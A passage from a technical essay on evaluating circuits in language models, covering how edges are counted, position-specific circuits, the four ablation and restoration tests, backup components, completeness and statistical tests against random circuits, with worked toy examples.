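edges. The first term counts the same-token edges. The second counts the query, key and value connections of the 144 heads for every pair of a reading token and a token it can read, including itself. With the 12 tokens of a Greater-Than prompt, the total is 423,588. (The published figure, "423,59.0", contains a misprint but starts with nearly the same digits.) Haklay and colleagues give an average of about 593,000 edges for IOI in GPT-2 small, roughly 18 times as many as in the graph without positions, and about 25.7 million for IOI in Llama-3-8B.

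They plot both kinds of circuit against the number of edges. They describe a circuit without positions as one that has to include the same edges at every position, which suggests that they count every copy, but the paper doesn't state the rule. The difference could be large. Consider an all-position circuit with 100 edges and 30 heads on a Greater-Than prompt:

| Counting rule | Size of the same circuit |
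|---|---|
| Each edge once | 100 |
| Each edge once per token | 1,200 |
| Each edge once per token, plus all connections between tokens in its 30 heads | 8,220 |

A position-specific circuit with 1,000 edges is ten times as large as this circuit by the first counting rule and about one-eighth as large by the last. The choice of rule could therefore account for a size difference of almost two orders of magnitude.

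Counting an edge separately at each token position is reasonable if circuit size is meant to show how much of the model's computation the test leaves intact. But if the goal is to show how much a person has to read, it is better to count the edge once, because "this edge, at every token" is a short description. Reporting both counts would let readers judge.

Position-specific circuits can also be smaller on Greater-Than because the corrupted prompt changes only the last two digits of the starting year, which are the eighth token. Resample ablation has no effect at the seven tokens before it, so PEAP gives every same-token edge there a score of zero and can leave it out. A circuit without positions has to include a copy of each same-token edge at every token. If the edge count includes all these copies, seven of every twelve add to the circuit's size without affecting its score.

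An experimenter can avoid the counting problem by keeping the same edges and changing only the positions. They can take a position-specific circuit, restore each edge at every token, and measure how the score changes, much as Miller and colleagues did for circuits found by hand.

### Limits of schemas

A schema requires the same spans in the same order in every prompt, but in IOI the indirect object comes before the subject in some prompts ("When Mary and John") and after it in others ("When John and Mary"). Haklay and colleagues therefore treated these as separate datasets with separate schemas, and their main results cover only the prompts in which the indirect object comes first. Putting both names in one span would allow a single schema, but it would mix the signals from the two names, which the model has to tell apart. Less regular text would be even harder to fit into a fixed order.

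A task also has no single correct schema. Haklay and colleagues say it isn't clear in advance which kinds of schema will best balance size and faithfulness, or whether people would tend to design those kinds. A low score may therefore mean that the search missed something or that a span grouped tokens with different roles.

*Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025), a study of how Gemma-2 2B learns from examples in its prompt, uses a coarser unit. Its circuits consist of connections between positions, where a position can contain several tokens, such as the whole input or output of an example. If a position has any role in the circuit, the test keeps all the connections within it. Such a circuit can show that information has to pass from one example to another, but a high score doesn't show which connections within a position are necessary. Even at this level, the patching experiments took a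 lot of compute, which limited the size of the test sets.

### Do shared edges act at the same positions?

Haklay and colleagues conclude that looking for circuits without considering how they differ between positions doesn't make sense in practice. The harm from ignoring positions probably depends on the task. Bayat Makou and colleagues made one decision per edge for their copying task. They divided words into four bands by how often each appears in the training data, and searched for a separate circuit in each band. The circuits had different edges, but they largely worked on prompts from the other bands.

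The edges shared by all the circuits could still act at different positions for rare and common words. When Bayat Makou and colleagues broke down the attribution scores by position, they found only small differences between the bands. Between 64% and 74% of the attribution was at the last token, where the model makes its prediction. If most of an edge's effect is at one token, deciding once whether to include that edge at every position loses less than it would in a task like IOI, where different steps happen at different words.

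But the breakdown can't show much about the earlier part of the computation. The 17 tokens before the repeated words had no attribution, because the clean and corrupted prompts are identical there. Signed scores can also cancel, so the analysis couldn't separate the effects of edges from those of positions. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore make no claim about whether the model handles rare and common words differently at particular positions.

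Another of their experiments avoids the blind spot by using two prompts with different words throughout. They copied the residual stream at one position from the first prompt into the second and checked whether the model then gave the first prompt's answer. Of the 14 positions they tried, only the last token had this effect. However, they copied it at the layer where this worked best, which was late in most of the models. By that layer the answer has already reached the last token, so the result doesn't show which positions matter in earlier layers.

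### Circuits for single prompts

Drawing a separate graph for each prompt removes the need to match positions. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Franco and colleagues did this for IOI by tracing information through a single run of the model, without patching. In GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, the circuits for individual prompts fell into families that corresponded to prompt templates. The same Name Mover Head could carry quite different internal signals in different templates while keeping the same general role.

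If so, averaging over templates may combine several mechanisms into a circuit that describes none of them exactly. A schema wouldn't prevent this, because it matches positions by their role in the sentence. But Franco and colleagues didn't test whether a circuit from one family also works on prompts from another. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits with different edges often do, so the families may differ less in what they compute than their graphs suggest.

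Attribution graphs, which show how the active parts of a model influence one another on a single prompt, have the same strength and weakness. Each node belongs to a particular token, so the graph doesn't lose information by summing scores over positions. But a graph of "When John and Mary went to the store" is evidence about that sentence only. To make a claim about IOI in general, a researcher has to match its nodes to nodes in the graphs of other prompts, and when the prompts differ in length, that again means deciding which tokens have the same role.

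## Ablating the circuit or ablating everything else

Most of the tests so far keep the circuit running and disable its complement. An experimenter can also disable the circuit and keep the rest, or run the corrupted prompt and put clean activations back. Miller and colleagues combine these options into four tests and state the result each should produce if the circuit does the task. The last column adds the kind of claim each test supports.

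| Test | Prompt | What the experimenter overwrites | Expected result | Bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate the circuit | Clean | The circuit, with corrupted values | Performance vanishes | Necessity |
| Restore the circuit | Corrupted | The circuit, with clean values | Performance returns | Sufficiency |
| Ablate the complement | Clean | The complement, with corrupted values | Performance persists | Sufficiency |
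| Restore the complement | Corrupted | The complement, with clean values | Performance stays absent | Necessity |

A circuit is necessary if the model can't do the task without it, and sufficient if the circuit can do the task on its own. Neither property implies the other.

Many papers call the ablation of clean activations "noising" and their restoration "denoising". Bayat Makou and colleagues give the usual reading, in which noising a component tests whether it is necessary and denoising it tests whether it is sufficient. This reading works only if the experimenter patches the component the claim is about, because noising everything else tests whether that component is sufficient.

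Miller and colleagues tabulated seven earlier studies, of which four ablated the complement and three restored the circuit. Both methods test whether the circuit is sufficient, but they can give very different scores.

### How restored activations leak out of the circuit

Consider a model with three components:

$$A = x, \qquad B = A, \qquad D = A, \qquad \text{output} = B + D$$

The input *x* is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, so the output is 2 on the first and 0 on the second. Suppose a researcher claims that the circuit is *A* and *B*. This leaves out *D*, which supplies half of the output. The four node-level tests give:

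1. Ablating the circuit on the clean prompt sets *A* and *B* to 0. *D* copies *A*, so it also falls to 0, and the output is 0 (0% of the clean output).
2. Restoring the circuit on the corrupted prompt sets *A* and *B* to 1. *D* copies the restored *A*, and the output is 2 (100%).
3. Ablating the complement on the clean prompt sets *D* to 0. *A* and *B* still equal 1, so the output is 1 (50%).
4. Restoring the complement on the corrupted prompt sets *D* to 1. *A* and *B* still equal 0, so the output is 1 (50%).

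The circuit passes the first two tests perfectly and fails the other two. In the second test, the experimenter overwrites only the circuit, and the model recomputes everything else. *D* therefore receives the clean value from *A* and computes its usual output, and the test attributes *D*'s effect to the circuit. In the third test, the experimenter holds *D* at its corrupted value, so it can't respond to *A*. Miller and colleagues make the same point about transformers, where restoring a circuit lets the clean signal flow through edges outside it, whereas ablating the complement confines the signal to the circuit.

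Information can also leak in the other direction, through the stored clean activations. If the claimed circuit were *B* alone, restoring its clean activation would recover 50% of the output, although *B* contributes nothing without *A*. Ablating the complement would corrupt *A* and leave *B* with 0.

A "circuit" consisting of the embedding alone passes the first two tests in any model, on any task. Ablating only the embedding on a clean prompt turns the run into an ordinary run on the corrupted prompt, and restoring only the embedding on a corrupted prompt turns the run into an ordinary clean run. These tests can show that the task information passes through a part of the model, but not that this part contains the whole mechanism.

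Miller and colleagues list the docstring study among the three that restored the circuit. If so, its 58% accuracy includes any effect of the other heads processing the restored activations, so it isn't directly comparable to a score from ablating the complement.

### AND, OR and backup components

Even without a leak, a circuit can pass one kind of test and fail the other. Suppose two components *P* and *Q* both equal 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the claimed circuit is *P*.

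If the output is 1 only when *P* and *Q* are both 1, *P* is necessary but not sufficient. Ablating it destroys performance, but restoring it does nothing while *Q* is corrupted. If the output is 1 when either component is 1, *P* is sufficient but not necessary. Restoring it brings back the full output, but ablating it changes nothing, because *Q* still produces the answer.

A third case is a backup that works only when the main component fails:

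$$N = x, \qquad R = x(1 - N), \qquad \text{output} = N + R$$

On the clean prompt, *N* outputs 1 and the backup *R* outputs 0. If the experimenter ablates *N*, *R*'s output rises to 1 and the output doesn't change.

| Model and claimed circuit | Ablate circuit (should be 0%) | Restore circuit (should be 100%) | Ablate complement (should be 100%) | Restore complement (should be 0%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
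| Leak, circuit *A* and *B* | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| AND, circuit *P* | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| OR, circuit *P* | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Backup, circuit *N* | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

In the AND and OR models, the two necessity tests agree and so do the two sufficiency tests, because *P* and *Q* don't affect each other. In the backup model, the necessity tests disagree. Ablating *N* causes *R* to produce the answer instead, while restoring the complement holds *R* at its clean value of 0. Both results are correct, because *N* produced the answer in the normal run but the model could have produced it without *N*.

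AND and OR structures also affect searches that patch one component at a time. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Heimersheim and Nanda, which found that noising misses the parallel components of an OR structure and denoising misses the components of an AND structure. A greedy search such as ACDC would typically remove the first branch of an OR that it tests, because the second still works, and then have to keep the second. The resulting circuit is sufficient, but ablating it may leave the model's performance intact.

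The sports circuit appears to be necessary but not sufficient. Ablating it destroyed performance, but the circuit scored 0% when resampled activations in its complement carried a different player's sport.

Backups are also common in real models. Wang and colleagues found them among the Name Movers in GPT-2 small, and McGrath and colleagues (2023) gave the name Hydra effect to the wider phenomenon, in which other heads increase their contributions after an important head is ablated. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe a study of Llama-2 7B in which several pathways wrote the answer in parallel during step-by-step reasoning. This is closer to the OR case, because the pathways are active without any ablation. The same paper cites a theoretical result by Rohweder and colleagues (2026) that training on hierarchically structured data spreads predictive power over several components, so others can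 compensate for the loss of one.

For this reason, a small drop in performance after ablating a circuit is weak evidence that the circuit was inactive. The circuit may have produced the behavior on its own, with other components compensating only after the ablation.

### Direct and indirect effects

The reader who argued that a clear enough question has a correct ablation also suggested classifying the four tests by the effects they measure. A circuit's direct effect doesn't depend on the rest of the model, while its indirect effect passes through the rest. In this proposal, ablating the complement shows whether the direct effect is sufficient, and restoring the circuit shows whether the indirect effect is sufficient. Ablating the circuit shows whether the direct effect is necessary, and restoring the complement shows whether the indirect effect is necessary. One of the researchers welcomed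 the idea and said they should probably have connected ablations more to the literature on causality.

The distinction is useful, but the labels need correcting because restoring the circuit doesn't isolate the indirect effect. In the leak example, it restores both the direct contribution of *B* and the contribution of *D*, so it measures the total effect.

The labels for the two necessity tests also seem to be the wrong way round. When an experimenter ablates the circuit, the rest of the model can respond, so the result includes indirect effects. When an experimenter restores the complement, the rest of the model can't respond. A more consistent version is:

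| | The rest of the model responds (total effect) | The experimenter fixes the rest (direct effect) |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Ablate the circuit | Restore the complement |
| Sufficiency | Restore the circuit | Ablate the complement |

This accounts for the leak and backup results. In the leak example, the circuit's total effect is 100% of the output, half of it direct and half through *D*. In the backup example, removing *N* has a direct effect of −100%, which *R* cancels when it can respond. Different results from two tests in the same row are therefore evidence that the circuit and its complement affect each other.

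### Completeness

Wang and colleagues wanted their IOI circuit to include backups, so faithfulness alone wasn't enough. Their completeness criterion requires the circuit and the full model to respond alike when the experimenter knocks out the same parts of both. For every subset *K* of the circuit *C*, the difference

$$\big|\,s(C\setminus K) - s(M\setminus K)\,\big|$$

should be small. Here *M* is the full model and *s* is the average logit difference. The first term keeps only the circuit without *K*, and the second keeps the whole model without *K*.

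In the backup example, the circuit *N* is faithful because it gives the full output with *R* ablated. But when *K* = {*N*} is removed from both the circuit and the full model, the circuit scores 0 and the full model scores 1, because *R* takes over. The circuit is therefore incomplete. Adding *R* to the circuit fixes this, since both then score 1 without *N*.

Completeness needs a matching definition of minimality. Removing *R* from the enlarged circuit changes nothing while *N* is working, so *R* would seem redundant if it were the only component removed. Under the IOI study's definition, as *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* summarises it, a component passes if adding it matters once some subset *K* has been removed. *R* passes because it matters once *N* is removed.

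A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so in practice a researcher can check only some of them. A circuit that passes those checks could still be missing a backup that responds to a different combination.

### Ablating the same complement in two ways

Two scores can seem to test different properties even when both come from ablating the circuit's complement. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a software library that reports a "causal patching" score and an "ablation faithfulness" score. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, a node-level circuit scored 1.00 on causal patching and 0.35 on ablation faithfulness.

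Both tests run the clean prompt, keep the circuit and ablate everything else, so neither score measures the effect of restoring the circuit. The patching test moves the edges outside the circuit towards their values from the corrupted run. In this experiment, the ablation test set the outputs of components outside the circuit to zero. Both scores are normalised so that the full model scores 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

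The gap between 1.00 and 0.35 is therefore mainly evidence about replacement values. It says nothing about whether the circuit is necessary.

The circuit kept 371 of the model's 528 heads and MLP blocks, about 70%. The other 157 apparently carry little information that distinguishes the clean prompt from the corrupted one, since replacing their values with corrupted ones doesn't lower the score. Setting them to zero also removes what they do on both prompts, which later components may depend on. A score of 1.00 with 70% of the components intact is a weak result for a method meant to find a small mechanism.

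Seth and colleagues found similar gaps elsewhere:

| Model and task | Corrupted values in the complement | Zeros in the complement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Phi-2, IOI | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, refusing harmful requests | 0.85 | −2.61 |

In GPT-2 small, three related search methods all scored 1.00 with corrupted values, but between 0.22 and 0.88 with zeros. All these scores come from a single random seed.

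The refusal circuit's negative score means that the model with components set to zero leaned further towards complying with harmful requests than the full model did with benign ones. Such scores can occur partly because of the scale. Resampling the whole model makes it behave exactly as it does on the corrupted prompt, so it scores 0. Setting the whole model to zero does not necessarily give a score of 0, so 0 has no special meaning for that test.

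Seth and colleagues also tested whether either score predicts how much accuracy a model keeps when the circuit is used to compress it. They ranked the components of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in ten ways, removed the lowest-ranked 30%, and measured accuracy on yes-or-no questions. Rankings with higher patching scores tended to preserve less accuracy (rank correlation −0.78). For compression by reducing numerical precision, the zero-ablation score predicted retained accuracy (0.73), but the patching score didn't reliably predict it (0.23). The −0.78 correlation comes from one model and one task, and in their wider tests the sign of this correlation changed between tasks.

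### What disappears along with the circuit

The unit also matters in necessity tests. Ablating a node removes everything it writes, including outputs that aren't part of the circuit. Miller and colleagues warn of such side effects.

Suppose the claimed circuit in the leak example is the edge from *A* to *B* and the edge from *B* to the output. Ablating only these two edges leaves the connection from *A* to *D* working, so the output is 1 (50%). A node-level ablation overwrites *A* itself, so *D* also loses its input and the output is 0. The node-level result makes the two edges look completely necessary, although half of the output doesn't pass through them.

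In an extreme case, the Pythia-160m circuit with one outgoing edge from each source node scores 100% in the node-level test of sufficiency. Ablating its nodes gives exactly the corrupted prompt's output, so it also passes the necessity test perfectly. Ablating a circuit at every token instead of only at its named positions can exaggerate its importance in a similar way.

Testing edges reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If the circuit in the leak example also includes the edge from the input to *A*, ablating the circuit's edges corrupts *A*, *D* copies the corrupted value, and the result is 0% again. Only a path-level test, which gives *B* and *D* separate copies of *A*, would return 50%.

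This affects how to read the strong necessity result in the Pythia study of word copying. Bayat Makou and colleagues gave the edges inside each circuit corrupted values and left the others running on the clean prompt. Accuracy was 0% for 69 of their 75 circuits and at most 0.44% (one of 225 prompts) for the other six. The average circuit size ranged from about 3% to 31% of the edges, depending on the model.

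The result is good evidence that each circuit contains something the task needs. But accuracy here requires the correct word to rank first in the whole vocabulary, so moderate damage could reduce it to zero, and every extra part that received a corrupted input added to the damage.

Ablating a whole circuit also doesn't show that every edge in it is necessary. In the four larger models, between 52% and 79% of edges were missing from at least one other circuit found with words from the same frequency band, and the circuits worked equally well. The circuits probably share some essential edges and differ in replaceable ones. Ablating a whole circuit removes both kinds, so it doesn't show which edges are which.

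### Testing circuits against random ones

A drop in performance after ablation is hard to interpret without knowing how much damage a comparable ablation would do elsewhere. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turns the requirements for a circuit into five statistical tests, all of which work with edges. Two of the tests compare the circuit with random circuits.

The first three tests are strict:

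- **Equivalence:** The circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to score higher on a given prompt. If Δ is the circuit's score minus the model's, the requirement is |P(Δ > 0) − ½| ≤ 0.1, so each should win between 40% and 60% of the time.
- **Independence:** With the circuit ablated, the remaining model's scores should be statistically independent of the full model's. If the remaining model still does better on the prompts that the full model finds easier, some task information has survived.
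- **Minimality:** Removing any edge should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To find out how much an irrelevant edge matters, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and removed one of the new edges.

A circuit fails the equivalence test if its logit difference is 0.01 too low on every prompt, but passes if it is 3 too high on half the prompts and 3 too low on the rest. The independence test is stricter than requiring 0% accuracy in one way, because it can detect information too weak to change any answer. However, the model left after ablating the circuit would pass if it gave the same high score on every prompt, because a constant is independent of everything. The minimality test removes one edge at a time from the circuit, so a circuit can fail it for including the backups that completeness requires.

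The two synthetic circuits behaved as expected. Of the four circuits from trained models, only the induction circuit, which repeats earlier text, passed the independence test, and it also passed the minimality test. The researchers could remove about 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit and about half of those in the Greater-Than circuit with little effect on faithfulness. As they removed more edges from the IOI circuit, faithfulness sometimes rose and sometimes fell, which they attribute to components such as the Negative Name Movers.

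Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than failing it. The null hypothesis in both tests is that the circuit meets the requirement, so a test with too few prompts can miss a real fault. The researchers didn't measure how often this happens.

The other two tests are more flexible. To test sufficiency, the researchers compared each circuit with 100 random circuits built from complete paths between input and output. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. The docstring and induction circuits beat random circuits containing 30%. In a similar comparison in 2026, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that each of their circuits beat 100 random edge sets of the same size. Their comparison is easier to pass because they didn't require the random edges to form connected paths.

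To test partial necessity, the researchers compared the damage from ablating each circuit with the damage from ablating a random one. Ablating any of the four circuits did more damage than ablating a random circuit of the same size from its complement, which is stronger evidence than a drop in performance alone. But when the researchers drew the random circuits from the whole model, ablating the published circuit didn't always do more damage. Those random circuits can include essential edges of the published one, so ablating them may be just as harmful.

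For IOI and Greater-Than, ablating the entire model did less damage than ablating only the circuit when using resample ablation, but not when using zero ablation. This may be because resampling the entire model produces the ordinary output for the corrupted prompt, while resampling only the circuit leaves clean components that push the output away from the answer. Suppose the circuit contributes +3 on the clean prompt, the complement contributes −1, and both contribute 0 on the corrupted prompt. The full model's output is 2. Ablating everything gives 0, a change of 2, but ablating only the circuit gives −1, a change of 3. The researchers conclude that the damage from ablating a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality, especially with resample ablation.
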